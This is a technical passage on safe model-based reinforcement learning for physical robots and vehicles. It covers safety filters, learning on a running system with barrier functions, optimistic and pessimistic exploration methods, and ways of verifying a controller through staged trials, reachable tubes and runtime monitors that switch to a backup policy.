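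Without the margin, most violations were small, which is typical of a controller that operates right at a limit it has estimated slightly wrong. Zhou and colleagues interpret the results as confirming the 2% failure rate, but that rate applies to single steps, while the table counts whole experiments. With an independent 2% chance of a miss at each step, only 13% of 100-step runs would have no miss. The experiments did better because a miss matters only when the system is close to the boundary and the error points outwards. How often that happens depends on the task, so the 98% cannot be assumed for another robot. Even 100 experiments without a violation would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 3% per experiment.

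The margin can also leave the filter with no permitted action. In the scalar system with h = 1 − |x|, η = 0.7 and S = 0.05, no control within the limits satisfies the condition beyond x = 0.97. The designer has to decide in advance what the controller does there, such as applying full control towards the target.

The filter is fast because Zhou and colleagues use a model in which the next state depends linearly on the control. Solving for the safe action took about 0.4 milliseconds, compared with about 3 milliseconds for a general model. The approach needs a rough physical model to start from and a designer who can write down h.

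### Learning the filter from imagined data

Dyna-SAuR, the method of Eisele and colleagues, learns the filter itself, from rollouts in a learned model. The designer supplies an initial data set and a definition of failure. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Train the dynamics model on all the data so far.
2. Train a filter inside the model to avoid failures and regions where the model is uncertain, until it passes a test.
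3. Train the control policy with the filter in place, and use both together to collect real data.
4. Return to step 1. With more data, the certain region grows and the next filter can allow more.

At each state, the filter draws a straight boundary through the set of possible actions and permits those on one side. A vector u of length less than 1 defines this boundary. It points towards the permitted actions, and its length sets how strict the filter is. If the action is a single number between −1 and 1, u = 0.25 permits actions above −0.5, and u = 0.75 permits only those above 0.5. Training includes a small penalty for the length of u, because otherwise the safest filter would permit almost nothing. Without this penalty, the filter still prevented failures but the robot performed worse.

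A straight boundary cannot represent every set of safe actions. For example, if a vehicle can avoid an obstacle by steering hard left or hard right but not by going straight, the filter has to exclude one of the two safe turns.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cartpole that has to reach a goal at the edge of its limits and on a walking robot with 17 state variables and six actions, with ten training runs each. The method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than three other methods, including one with a Lagrange multiplier, and no cartpole run had more than one failure. Among the safe methods, its reward was the highest on the cartpole and about equal to the best on the walker, but a method without any safety mechanism got a higher reward on both. On the walker, performance stopped improving early, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of expanding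 the certain region when there are many variables.

The filter is designed to keep the system safe with high probability over a finite period, and only where the model is accurate. Like other ensemble methods, it does not detect errors that all the networks share.

### Filters for robots with cameras

A robot that relies on a camera has no measured state on which to define h or a safe set. Its filter has to use the latent state of a world model, with a reachability function or safety-cost critic trained on latent rollouts. The filter can detect only the dangers that the latent state represents. The latent state of a model trained only to predict value may omit some dangers, so the model has to be trained on the safety cost as well.

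The filter's uncertainty threshold is also less reliable than it would be with measured states because, as Berger and colleagues found, ensemble disagreement can stay low while latent rollouts drift away from reality. This favours filters that look a short way ahead from the latest image and repeat the check at the next one. The drift is more of a problem for a filter that must predict many seconds ahead whether a backup policy would bring the robot to rest.

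### Matching the method to the error bound

The table runs roughly from the weakest promise to the strongest.

| Method | What it promises | What it needs | Main evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-cost critic with multiplier | Average safety cost within a budget | Accurate predictions of safety cost | CPO, with the same kind of budget, had more training violations than SAC on one task | Single runs can be dangerous, and a missed hazard drives λ to zero |
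| Sized penalty (SMBPO) | The optimal policy avoids violations | Failure within H steps, deterministic system, model set that contains the truth | Fewer violations than four safe methods on four simulated robots | Small risks remain worth taking |
| Learned reachability function (DRPO) | Limits hold with a chosen confidence | Correct learned distribution | Fewest training violations on four tasks | Distant failures fade, and nobody has checked the function |
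| Filter learned in the model (Dyna-SAuR) | High probability of safety over a finite period | Model accurate wherever the ensemble agrees | At least 100 times fewer failures than three other methods | Networks share an error |
| Barrier function with conformal margin | Long-run miss rate near a chosen value | Known h, errors that resemble past ones | 100% and 98% of experiments safe | Reacts only after the first large error |
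| Lyapunov function checked over a confidence band | Stability in a region with high probability | Valid band, few variables, initial stable policy | Simulated pendulum never fell in learning | Band too narrow, or too many grid points |
| Predictive control with tightened limits and backup | Limits hold at every step | Valid error bound, backup policy | Proof under the error bound | Real error exceeds the bound |
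| Perfect safety filter | No violations and no loss of reward | Exact viability kernel | No violations with a simulation-based filter | Kernel estimated from a wrong model |

In the hypothetical collision, the delivery vehicle's model overestimated braking above 3 m/s, the highest recorded speed, and so predicted a safe stop. A safety-cost critic would therefore predict no cost, and a penalty for collisions would never apply. A conformal margin based on errors below 3 m/s would start close to zero and grow only after the first wrong prediction, when the vehicle would already be braking too late.

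Dyna-SAuR would keep the vehicle below 3 m/s if the ensemble disagreed above that speed. A tightened plan or a checked certificate would prevent the collision if the designer had widened the error bound to include weaker braking. Until a test on an open track measures braking at higher speeds, the designer can set a hard limit of 3 m/s, a speed from which the vehicle is known to stop within 0.9 metres.

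## Learning on the running system

A speed limit of 3 m/s keeps the delivery vehicle from hitting the wall, but it also prevents the controller from collecting data on braking at higher speeds. A dynamics model improves only where the controller collects data, and the missing data are often near the limits. A controller that learns while it runs therefore has to approach those limits without crossing them.

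How close it has to go depends on the system. In the scalar system x′ = 2x + bu without noise, b is the same everywhere, so one step with any non-zero control is enough to determine it. The vehicle's braking changes abruptly at 3 m/s, so slower runs, however many, don't show how it brakes above that speed.

Data can also be uninformative because the controller behaves too regularly. Suppose both coefficients of x′ = ax + bu are unknown and the controller always applies u = −1.62x. Every measurement then satisfies x′ = 0.38x, which fits a = 2 and b = 1 but also a = 2.81 and b = 1.5. The data can distinguish these pairs only if the controller varies its response to x. Control engineers use the term persistent excitation for sufficient variation, and they usually produce it by adding a probing signal to the control, which disturbs the system.

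### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

Control theorists have a long tradition of learning during operation, mostly in continuous time. They write the dynamics as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f is the drift (the motion without control) and g is the effect of the control. Over a short time Δ, the undiscounted Bellman equation says that V(x) is the lowest possible sum of the cost ℓ(x, u)Δ and the value at the new state, x + ẋΔ. That value is approximately V(x) + ∇V(x)ẋΔ, where ∇V is the slope of V. Subtracting V(x) from both sides and dividing by Δ gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

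0 = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + ∇V(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) }

In words, under the best control, the value falls at exactly the rate at which the system incurs cost. If the cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R weight deviations and control effort, the best control has a formula:

u = −½R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V(x)ᵀ

The controller therefore needs only g and the slope of V to choose u, without a search. For ẋ = x + u with cost x² + u², the solution is V = 2.41x² and u = −2.41x. Most nonlinear systems have no such closed-form solution, so the controller has to approximate V.

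### An actor and a critic that learn together

In *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, Cohen and Belta (2023) trace the online method to Vamvoudakis and Lewis, who solved the problem for known dynamics in 2010. A critic approximates the value function V, and an actor with its own weights supplies the control. With these approximations, the expression that the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation sets to zero is generally nonzero. Its value is the Bellman error, which the algorithm is designed to reduce.

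For the example above, take a critic V = wx² and an actor u = −kx. The Bellman error is

[ 1 + k² − 2w(k − 1) ]x²

With w = k = 2, the error equals x². Raising w to 2.5 removes it. If the actor then raises k to 2.5, a new error appears, and lowering w to 2.42 removes that one. One more round gives w = 2.41, the correct answer. On a running system, the actor and the critic instead change gradually and at the same time.

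At x = 0, the Bellman error is zero for any w and k. A controller that has brought the system to its target therefore stops learning, even if its weights are wrong. Disturbing the system would produce more data, but on a real machine this uses energy and can push the state towards a limit.

As Cohen and Belta describe it, Kamalapurkar and colleagues reduced the need for shaking by using a learned model. The model predicts ẋ at any state, so the algorithm can compute the Bellman error at states the system has never visited:

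1. Measure the state and update the estimate of the drift f.
2. Choose several points around the current state and use the model to compute the Bellman error at each.
3. Adjust the critic to reduce the error at the current state and at the chosen points.
4. Move the actor's weights towards the critic's and apply the resulting control.

The designer can spread the points widely enough for the critic to learn, so the real trajectory no longer has to supply all the variety. But systems with many state variables can require a very large number of points.

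Unlike Dyna, this method uses no rollouts, so prediction errors do not accumulate over steps. But the critic still learns the value function of the model. If the learned drift in the example were 0 instead of x, the critic would converge to V = x² and the actor to u = −x. On the real system, this control would leave every deviation unchanged.

### Separating safety from learning

Several earlier methods added a barrier function to the cost, so that the controller would learn to avoid the limits. Cohen and Belta object that such a controller is safe only once it has learned well enough, and nobody can check the conditions for that in advance. They leave the cost alone and add a correction to the actor's control:

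u = actor's control − (c/2)R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇B(x)ᵀ

B is zero at the target and grows without limit towards the edge of the safe set, and c sets the strength of the correction. The system provably never leaves the safe set, however wrong the critic and the learned drift are. The proof requires only that the actor's weights stay bounded, which the algorithm enforces, and that the control can always push the system away from the edge. The correction uses g, which the designer must know, but not the learned drift.

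The proof does not limit the size of the control. If the safe set in the scalar example runs from −1 to 1, with B = (x²/(1−x²))² and c = 1, the correction is −0.002 at x = 0.1, −0.6 at x = 0.5 and −213 at x = 0.9. A motor limited to 1 cannot deliver a correction of −213. Even with an unlimited motor, a digital controller that acts fifty times a second would be dangerous, because holding that correction for one step would move the state to about −3.4, far outside the safe set. Cohen and Belta warn that a small c can produce large and rapidly changing controls near the edge of the safe set.

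They also prove that the state and the weight errors eventually stay within a bounded range. This result requires sufficiently varied data and further conditions that depend on unknown quantities, so a designer cannot confirm them beforehand. The safety proof doesn't require these conditions.

Their first simulation has two state variables and a drift with three unknown parameters. The system reached its target without leaving the safe set when the correction was on, but broke the limits several times on a run without it that also reached the target. When they put the barrier function in the cost instead, the system broke the limits early on and became safe later. This example does not quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions, since the control has no effect when the second state variable is zero, but the drift happens to move the system inwards at that part of the safe set's edge.

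The second simulation shows that staying safe can prevent a controller from finishing its task. A robot had to reach a target behind a round obstacle. When it used the exact optimal controller for the obstacle-free task, with the correction added, it stopped in front of the obstacle and stayed there. With the learning controller, the robot also got stuck at first, but the controller's weights kept changing until the robot found a way round. This is one favourable run, and the theorems do not guarantee that a robot will escape.

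### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

Methods based on probabilistic models allow more of the dynamics to be unknown. They keep a set of all models consistent with the data, often defined by the confidence bands of a Gaussian process. A plan counts as safe only if it is safe in every model in the set (pessimism), but it is worth exploring if at least one of these models predicts a high reward or an informative measurement (optimism).

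In the delivery vehicle example, braking above 3 m/s is somewhere between 2 and 5 m/s². Under optimistic assumptions, a speed of 4 m/s is attractive because the vehicle would reach the wall sooner and might still be able to brake late. Under pessimistic assumptions, the vehicle must allow for the worst-case stopping distance of 2.65 metres. It can therefore test its brakes from 4 m/s when it is ten metres from the wall, and so measure how strongly it brakes at that speed. If the designer couldn't rule out a complete loss of braking above 3 m/s, the vehicle could not run the test, because no stopping distance would be enough.

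### Keeping a way back to a safe set

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, apply this idea to a system that nobody resets. The designer supplies a safe set, a region in which a known policy can hold the system forever under every plausible model. Their algorithm, SageDynX, then repeats these steps:

1. Find the highest reward that any plausible model allows.
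2. Find the policy with the highest guaranteed reward among those that respect the limits and end in the safe set under every plausible model.
3. If the two rewards are close enough, return to the safe set, adopt the policy from step 2 and stop exploring.
4. Otherwise, find a plan that is safe under every plausible model and passes through a state where the model is uncertain.
5. Follow it until an informative measurement arrives, update the model and plan again from there.

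The system always has a safe route back to the safe set, but it rarely has to take it. If the controller cannot safely reach any uncertain state, it returns to the safe set and looks for a plan from there.

In step 4, the controller may miss the state it wants to measure, because it doesn't know the dynamics it is steering with. Prajapat and colleagues show that it learns something anyway. If the system passes close to the intended state, it gathers the data it wanted. If it misses by a wide margin, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the measurements there are informative. To guarantee this, the uncertainty at the planned state has to be at least

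ε_c + L_w(ε_c + η)(1 + G + … + Gᴴ⁻¹)

Here ε_c is the uncertainty at which a measurement counts as informative, η is the largest possible noise, H is the number of planned steps, and L_w limits how fast the uncertainty changes between neighbouring states. G is L_w plus the largest factor by which the controlled system multiplies a deviation in one step. With ε_c = η = 0.01, L_w = 0.1 and H = 20, the threshold is 0.028 if G is 0.9 but 0.38 if G is 1.2. The guarantee thus allows much more uncertainty to remain when the system amplifies deviations.

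With high probability, SageDynX stays within the limits at every step, stops exploring after a finite time, and ends with a policy close to the best one that the controller can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. If the only route to a better policy leads through unsafe behaviour, the controller will never find it. The safety guarantee has no time limit, but the reward guarantee covers only a finite number of steps.

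The theory gives little idea of how long exploration takes in practice. Prajapat and colleagues compare their upper bound on the number of measurements with a lower bound, the minimum that any algorithm needs. For a common smooth kernel, the two bounds differ only in logarithmic factors, so they call the exploration strategy close to optimal. But these factors depend on the number of state variables. With six variables and an error tolerance of 0.01, the two bounds differ by a factor of nearly a million, ignoring constants.

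The experiments used a simulated drone with six state variables, flying a heart-shaped path in disturbed air, and a simulated racing car with four state variables. Averaged over ten runs, SageDynX's total deviation from the path of a controller with perfect knowledge was about a tenth that of two alternatives in both experiments. One alternative did not learn, and the other explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before starting the task. Computing a plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time control.

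### Falling back on a cautious policy

A designer may have no safe set but already have a cautious policy, for example from a simulator. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use one as a backup policy in an algorithm called SOOPER. The limit is a budget d for the expected discounted total of safety costs. At step t, the controller may take the action a that the learning policy proposes only if

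c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹c_{t−1} + γᵗQ(s, a) < d

The terms before Q are the safety costs so far. Q is a pessimistic estimate of all further costs if the controller takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If the total reaches the budget, the backup policy acts instead. Suppose the budget d is 1, γ is 0.99, and the discounted costs after 100 steps add up to 0.4. The proposed action is then allowed if Q is below 0.6/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6.

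SOOPER makes Q pessimistic by adding an uncertainty penalty to each predicted safety cost. The learning policy trains on model rollouts, which end wherever the backup policy would take over. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the backup policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 40, training favors staying in control wherever the learning policy can safely earn more than 40. A bonus for uncertain states encourages exploration.

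Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode with high probability. They also bound the total reward lost during learning relative to the best safe policy. The bound is proportional to √N × Γ^3.5, where N is the number of episodes and Γ is the maximum information the data can provide about the dynamics. The average loss per episode therefore approaches zero if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N.

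In each of five simulated tasks, SOOPER started from a policy trained with the wrong dynamics and stayed within the budget throughout learning. Two standard methods and SAILR, an earlier method with a backup policy, started from the same policies. None of them stayed within the budget and earned clearly more reward than SOOPER.

The researchers also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive round three tyres, with a new action chosen sixty times a second. Over five training runs, the reward rose to roughly twice that of the backup policy. The average safety cost across the runs stayed within the budget, but individual runs may have exceeded it.

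### Testing a policy in many sampled models

Pessimism requires computing the worst model in the set, which is generally impossible for complex systems. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw M models at random instead. Their method, SBSRL, chooses the policy that maximizes predicted reward while staying within a slightly reduced budget in all M models.

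If M is large enough, at least one sampled model is probably within a small distance ζ of the real system, and the reduction in the budget covers the remaining gap. The proof requires

M ≥ log δ / log( 1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))) )

where δ is the permitted probability of failure, n is the number of state variables, B limits how far the real dynamics can depart from the initial model, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. For four state variables, B = 2 and 95% confidence, M has to be at least 9,000 even if φ is zero. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their Gaussian-process experiments. Their main experiments also drew a new random prediction at every step, which the theory does not cover.

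Thirty models were nevertheless enough to keep a simulated pendulum and a cartpole within their budgets in every episode. When the researchers checked only the average model, both systems exceeded their budgets. The experiments therefore support checking many models, but not the specific guarantee.

SBSRL requires each policy to pass through a minimum total of uncertainty, whereas SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty. The designer must tune the weight of such a bonus, and too large a weight can send the robot to places irrelevant to the task. If SBSRL's minimum is 5 and the most rewarding safe policy already collects 7, the requirement changes nothing, but if that policy collects only 2, the controller has to choose a more informative one. Exploration ends once no safe policy reaches the minimum. On the pendulum, this method led to a good policy sooner than spending the first three or five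 episodes purely on exploration.

A neural-network version also learned online on a real car that had to avoid tyres, after training on recorded drives. In three training runs, it improved on the initial policy and stayed within its budget. A version that used only the average safety estimate had higher costs during training. Vignola and colleagues say that the neural-network version does not inherit the guarantees.

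Manish Prajapat and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich are co-authors of all three papers, so the results still need confirmation by an independent group.

### What the designer has to know in advance

All four methods need prior knowledge, because a controller that knows nothing cannot tell whether its first action is safe.

| Method | Given in advance | Safety guarantee | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Belta | Effect of the control, barrier function, a form for the drift | Limits hold at all times if the control is unlimited | None |
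| SageDynX | Safe set and a policy that stays in it, smoothness constants, noise bound | Limits hold at every step with high probability | None |
| SOOPER | Backup policy, initial set of models, smoothness constants, Gaussian noise | Expected safety cost within budget in every episode, with high probability | After each episode |
| SBSRL | Initial model, at least one policy safe in every initially plausible model, smoothness constants, Gaussian noise | Expected safety cost within budget in every episode, with high probability | After each episode |

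The smoothness constants limit how quickly the dynamics can change between states, so they determine how far the controller can generalise from its data. Suppose the vehicle has measured braking of 5 m/s² at 3 m/s, and its designer assumes that this changes by at most 10 m/s² for each extra metre per second. At 3.1 m/s, the brakes should then still deliver at least 4 m/s². But the tyres start to slip and braking jumps down to 2 m/s², so no smoothness constant is correct. Slowing from 3.1 to 3 m/s takes 15 cm instead of the 8 cm allowed for.

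If the constants allow too little change, the set of models excludes the real system and an unsafe plan can pass every check. If they allow too much, the set stays so wide that no plan that leaves the starting region can pass. A designer who is unsure can run the first tests where a mistake would do little harm. Ten metres from the wall, the extra 7 cm would be safe, and the measurement would reveal the slip.

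SageDynX can reliably return the system to safety only if its safe set is correct. As with a safety filter, overestimating the strength of the control makes unrecoverable states look safe, so the controller can return the system to a state from which it later fails.

SOOPER depends on its backup policy in a similar way. The policy has to be safe wherever it might take over, which may be far from the states where the designer tested it. If the model underestimates the policy's safety cost, the controller switches to it too late. The theorem assumes that, from every state, the backup policy's expected safety cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy, which is difficult to check on a real robot.

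SageDynX's safety margins are too thin if the noise bound is too low, as in predictive control with tightened limits. A bound that is too high makes the controller explore less and end up with a worse policy.

SOOPER and SBSRL can assume Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, because they limit only the average safety cost. Their theoretical safety margins grow as the noise shrinks, for the same reason as the bounds based on total variation distance. The designer of a very precise machine would therefore have to choose smaller margins by experiment.

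The most important input to Cohen and Belta's method is g. In a system with one state variable and one control, a worn motor with 60% of its assumed strength would still keep the system within the limit, because the correction grows until it is strong enough, provided that the motor can deliver it. If g has the wrong sign, for example because someone reversed the motor's wiring, the correction pushes the system towards the limit.

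### When nobody can reset the system

SOOPER and SBSRL learn in episodes. After each one, the robot is returned to a starting position and the safety guarantee begins again. An earlier method by Berkenkamp and colleagues, which certified a growing stable region for a pendulum, relies on a manual reset at every time step, according to Wendl and colleagues.

A chemical plant or a drone in the air has to continue from whatever state it is in. Resetting the system during training can hide danger at the end of an episode. SBSRL counts safety costs over a fixed number of steps, so a car can finish an episode within budget while heading for a wall too fast to stop. Resetting the car at that point prevents a recorded violation, but without the reset it would hit the wall. SageDynX avoids this by requiring every plan to end in the safe set.

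SOOPER's budget applies indefinitely, but discounting weakens its protection over a long run. In the earlier example, the discounted safety costs so far were 0.4 and the budget was 1. If no further costs arise until step 510, about ten seconds into a run at fifty steps a second, the system could commit a violation at every step from then on without exceeding the budget. Restarting the sum at intervals would restore the protection, but would also renew the budget each time. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both name learning without resets as an open problem for their methods.

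Prajapat and colleagues compare SageDynX with five other kinds of method, and find that only SageDynX does all of the following: handle unknown dynamics without resets, stay safe during and after learning, and guarantee near-optimal reward. Safety filters can also work without resets, but they usually lose the reward guarantees of the algorithm they protect. But SageDynX needs a safe set where it already knows the dynamics accurately and can steer between any two states within a known time. A robot that can stand still and move slowly may have such a set, but an aircraft that has to keep moving forwards needs a more complicated one, such as a holding pattern.

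A system that runs for months also changes. SageDynX, SOOPER and SBSRL all assume fixed dynamics, and each new measurement can only remove models from the set. Suppose early data show that b lies between 0.97 and 1.03, and the motor then wears until b is 0.9. The set then no longer contains the real system, and more data cannot add it back. The controller would have to discard old data or widen the set as the motor ages, and the proofs don't cover either method.

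## Testing the controller before and during use

The guarantees for learning on a running system depend on assumptions about noise, smoothness and fixed dynamics, any of which may be wrong for a particular machine. Before relying on a controller, an engineer has to compare its predictions with what the machine does, and repeat the comparison as the machine wears.

*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes evidence at four levels: model (how accurate the predictions are), planning (what the controller chooses based on them), behaviour (what happens when the system acts), and operational (monitoring, intervention and updates over long use). Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at another. A model that is accurate on average can still rank a dangerous plan first, and a robot with a bad model can complete 300 runs without a collision because a safety filter replaces its worst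 actions.

The survey separately classifies studies by how directly they test the model. Some examine the learned model itself, some examine a neighbouring component such as a safety filter, and some examine a whole robot without isolating the model's contribution. Others provide only background. A successful trial on a real robot is direct evidence about the robot's behaviour but may reveal little about the model.

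### Five tests, from recordings to real trials

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction error on held-out runs of the new policy | Where the model is wrong in the states this policy visits | Whether the errors change any decision |
| 2. Predicted value against measured return | Whether the critic is too optimistic | Whether the system breaks a limit |
| 3. Predicted against measured safety cost | Whether the controller underestimates danger | The rate of violations too rare to appear in the runs |
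| 4. Search for starting states that lead to violations | That a particular failure is possible | How often it happens, or that there are no others |
| 5. Staged trials on the real system | An upper limit on the failure rate in the tested conditions | Safety in other conditions or over an unlimited run |

The engineer can do the first four tests in an independent simulator, then repeat the first three in short supervised runs far from any limit.

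The held-out runs in test 1 have to come from the new policy, because an earlier policy visited other states. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) likewise notes that a verification guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the data. More data from the old distribution can make an error bound less reliable outside it. In *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a single error bound to recorded transitions of a simulated vehicle and drew a tube of that width around its predicted path. For plans that left the recorded region, the tube contained the whole real path in 42% of cases with 25 transitions, but in only 4.5% with 400. The extra transitions all came from the same corridor, so they narrowed the tube without adding information about the region the plans entered.

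For test 2, the engineer starts the controller from many states and compares the critic's estimate at each start with the discounted reward that follows. Grouping the starts by predicted value helps reveal errors that cancel in the overall average, such as estimates that are 20 too high in half the states and 20 too low in the rest. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, averaging 100 runs gives the mean to within about 4 at 95% confidence.

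Long rollouts in the model, scored without the critic, help show whether an error comes from the model or the critic. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 80 and the real return is 50. If the rollouts average 79, the critic has learned the model's values correctly and the model is wrong. If they average 50, the critic is wrong.

The controller also has to rank plans correctly. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends scoring the same set of plans in the learned model and in an independent simulator, although it notes that nobody has yet validated this as a standard method. Suppose the model scores three plans 10, 9 and 4, while the simulator scores them 6, 9 and 5. The controller picks the first plan, which scores 3 points lower in the simulator than the second. If the first plan also causes a collision in the simulator, the model has wrongly classed a dangerous plan as safe. Ranking plans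 correctly is still not enough if the planner never proposes a safe one.

Test 3 compares predicted and observed violation rates. If the model predicts a violation in 5% of runs, 200 runs should contain about ten. Eighteen or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the engineer should conclude that the model underestimates the danger. For rarer violations, the smallest distance to the limit in each run is more informative. If planned margins of 50 cm repeatedly turn out to be 20 cm, the model is wrong even though nothing has collided yet.

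Safety figures also need to be read alongside reward. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) found that two of the methods they compared looked safe on simulated drones mainly because the drones had learned to stay almost still.

Test 4 is necessary because random starts can miss a small dangerous region. If one start in 1,000 leads to a violation, 300 random starts have a 74% chance of missing every such start. A search instead changes the start step by step to reduce the safety margin. Searching only in the learned model finds only the failures that the model predicts. In the delivery vehicle's model, for example, a search would miss the start that led to the invented collision.

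Real trials should begin where a mistake does little harm, with a person or a backup controller ready to take over. The vehicle should start at low speed on an open track, then go faster, and only then drive near a wall. The engineer sets in advance the criteria for moving to the next stage, and records every near miss and takeover. A run in which the backup intervened tests the combined system, not the learned controller alone.

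### What 300 successful trials show

If each trial independently has the same probability p of a violation, the chance of 300 trials without one is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.00994. At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a violation therefore support only the claim that the violation rate is below about 1% per trial. One violation in the 300 trials would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a violation.

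The result applies only to the same controller under the same conditions, so three hundred runs on a dry floor do not establish such a limit for a wet floor. If the engineer changes the controller after a failure, the count of runs starts again from zero.

A 1% limit on the failure rate per trial is weak for a controller that runs continuously. If each trial lasts one minute, a controller with a 1% failure rate has a 55% chance of running for an hour without failure and less than a one-in-a-million chance of running for a day. Over an unlimited run, failure is eventually certain at any constant rate above zero, and no finite number of trials can rule out a very small rate.

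Trials can also end before a failure develops. In the scalar example with the worn motor, the deviation grows by about 3% per step. From 0.001, it takes about 320 steps to reach a limit of 10. Every 300-step trial from that start would pass, although each would have failed about 20 steps later. The problem would be visible in the final deviation of 5.6, so the engineer should check trends within each run as well as the number of violations.

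### Checking all starting states with reachable tubes

Trials sample individual paths, whereas reachability analysis can cover a whole set of starting states. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, apply it to a neural network model and policy:

1. Train the model on part of the recorded transitions.
2. Measure its errors on the rest, the validation data, and set a bound of three standard deviations for each state variable.
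3. Compute the forward reachable tube, which contains every state the system could reach from the starting set within a time T if the model's error stays within the bound.
4. If the tube touches no obstacle, judge the controller safe for that period.
5. Otherwise, compute the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which the system could hit an obstacle within T. The starting states outside it are safe.

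To compute the backward tube, the method uses a function V that is positive outside the obstacle and zero or negative inside it. Solving this equation backwards from time 0 to −T extends the region where V is not positive:

∂V/∂t + min{ 0, ∇V·f̂(s, π(s)) − (d₁|p₁| + … + dₙ|pₙ|) } = 0

Here f̂ is the model, π is the policy, d₁ to dₙ are the error bounds, and p₁ to pₙ are the components of ∇V, the slopes of V. The terms with d represent the worst error within the bounds, which always pushes the system towards the obstacle. The minimum with 0 keeps a state in the tube once the system can reach the obstacle from it.

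Gupta and Hwang tested the method on a simulated ground robot with two state variables. They trained models on 300, 600 and 1,000 transitions and took three policies from each. The method classified all nine policies as unsafe, in agreement with tubes computed from the true dynamics. Since none of the nine was safe, the test doesn't show whether the method would classify a safe policy as safe. More data or longer training did not consistently enlarge the set of safe starting states. For a simulated aircraft with three state variables, the method again classified the policy as unsafe and underestimated the safe set, a cautious error.

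The test's result depends on the error bound. If errors are normal and independent, each has a 0.27% chance of exceeding three standard deviations. With two variables and 100 steps, the chance that at least one error exceeds that bound is 42%. The greater danger is that the validation data come from different states than the controller will visit. Suppose the delivery vehicle's model has a typical speed error of 0.01 m/s per tenth of a second in recordings below 3 m/s. The bound is then 0.03 m/s, but the real error above 3 m/s is 0.3 m/s. Even with the worst error within the bound, the predicted stopping distance from 4 m/s is 1.7 metres, so braking 1.8 metres from the wall would pass the test.

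The tube also covers only the period up to time T. If every state the system can occupy at time T lies inside the starting set, the same argument applies from there, and the result extends indefinitely as long as the error bound holds. The time needed to compute the tube grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Gupta and Hwang cite software that has handled systems with ten state variables.

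### What later verification methods add

Ma and colleagues replace the three-standard-deviation rule with conformal prediction. They run the policy 1,000 times and choose error bounds that should contain a whole new trajectory with 90% probability. They then check 2,000 new starting states and compute a lower limit on the chance of staying safe:

( v − √( log(2/δ) / 2N ) ) × (1 − α)(1 − δ)

Here v is the share of starting states that pass, N = 2,000, α = 0.1 is the permitted chance that a trajectory leaves its bounds, and δ = 0.05 allows for the limited number of starting states. Even if every starting state passes, the result is only 83%. Checking more states could raise it to at most 85.5%. A stronger guarantee needs a smaller α, which widens the error bounds and makes it harder for any state to pass.

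On a simulated cartpole, Ma and colleagues' controller kept a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), compared with about 20 steps for the other methods. The method makes no assumption about the form of the dynamics, but the controller must observe the full state. The theorem also assumes that the 90% probability holds from every starting state, whereas conformal prediction normally guarantees it only on average across starting states.

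Huang and colleagues prove that, without some assumption about the model's error away from the data, no method can give a tube of finite width that is correct for every system consistent with the data. Their own method, which applies to fixed sequences of actions, therefore requires the designer to state a limit on how fast the error can change between states. Data can refute this limit, if two nearby measurements differ by too much, but cannot confirm it. In one experiment, the error changed almost 32 times faster than the stated limit. The measurements did not reveal this, and the method certified a plan that hit an obstacle.

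With a valid bound, the method usually did not certify plans far from the data. Collecting data where a learned policy would go raised the share of safe plans that the method could certify from 70% to 97%, with 400 measurements in both cases.

*From Global to Local* (2026) uses samples to estimate how far trajectories diverge under a learned policy. This gives a probabilistic certificate for a set of states, and further checks during operation can extend the certificate near the edge of that set.

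### When to hand over to the backup policy

During operation, a monitor compares each predicted state with the measured one. The difference, called the residual, can trigger the backup policy. So can high ensemble disagreement, a shrinking safety margin, late sensor data, or the planner's failure to find a permitted plan in time. If one of these signals is mild, the controller can first slow down or take another measurement.

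The backup has to take over while it can still prevent a violation. At 4 m/s, the delivery vehicle needs 2.65 metres to stop once it starts to slow. If detection takes 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, the vehicle travels 1.2 metres before then. The backup can therefore prevent a collision only if the fault appears at least 3.85 metres from the wall. The backup should also use different sensors or a different model where possible, so that one fault does not disable both controllers.

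A lower threshold detects smaller errors but causes more false alarms. At fifty steps a second, a threshold of three standard deviations on one normally distributed residual causes a false alarm about every seven seconds. Averaging the residual over a second reduces its random variation to about a seventh, which makes a lasting shift of half a standard deviation detectable. The average responds more slowly, so the monitor also needs a higher threshold on single residuals to catch large errors quickly.

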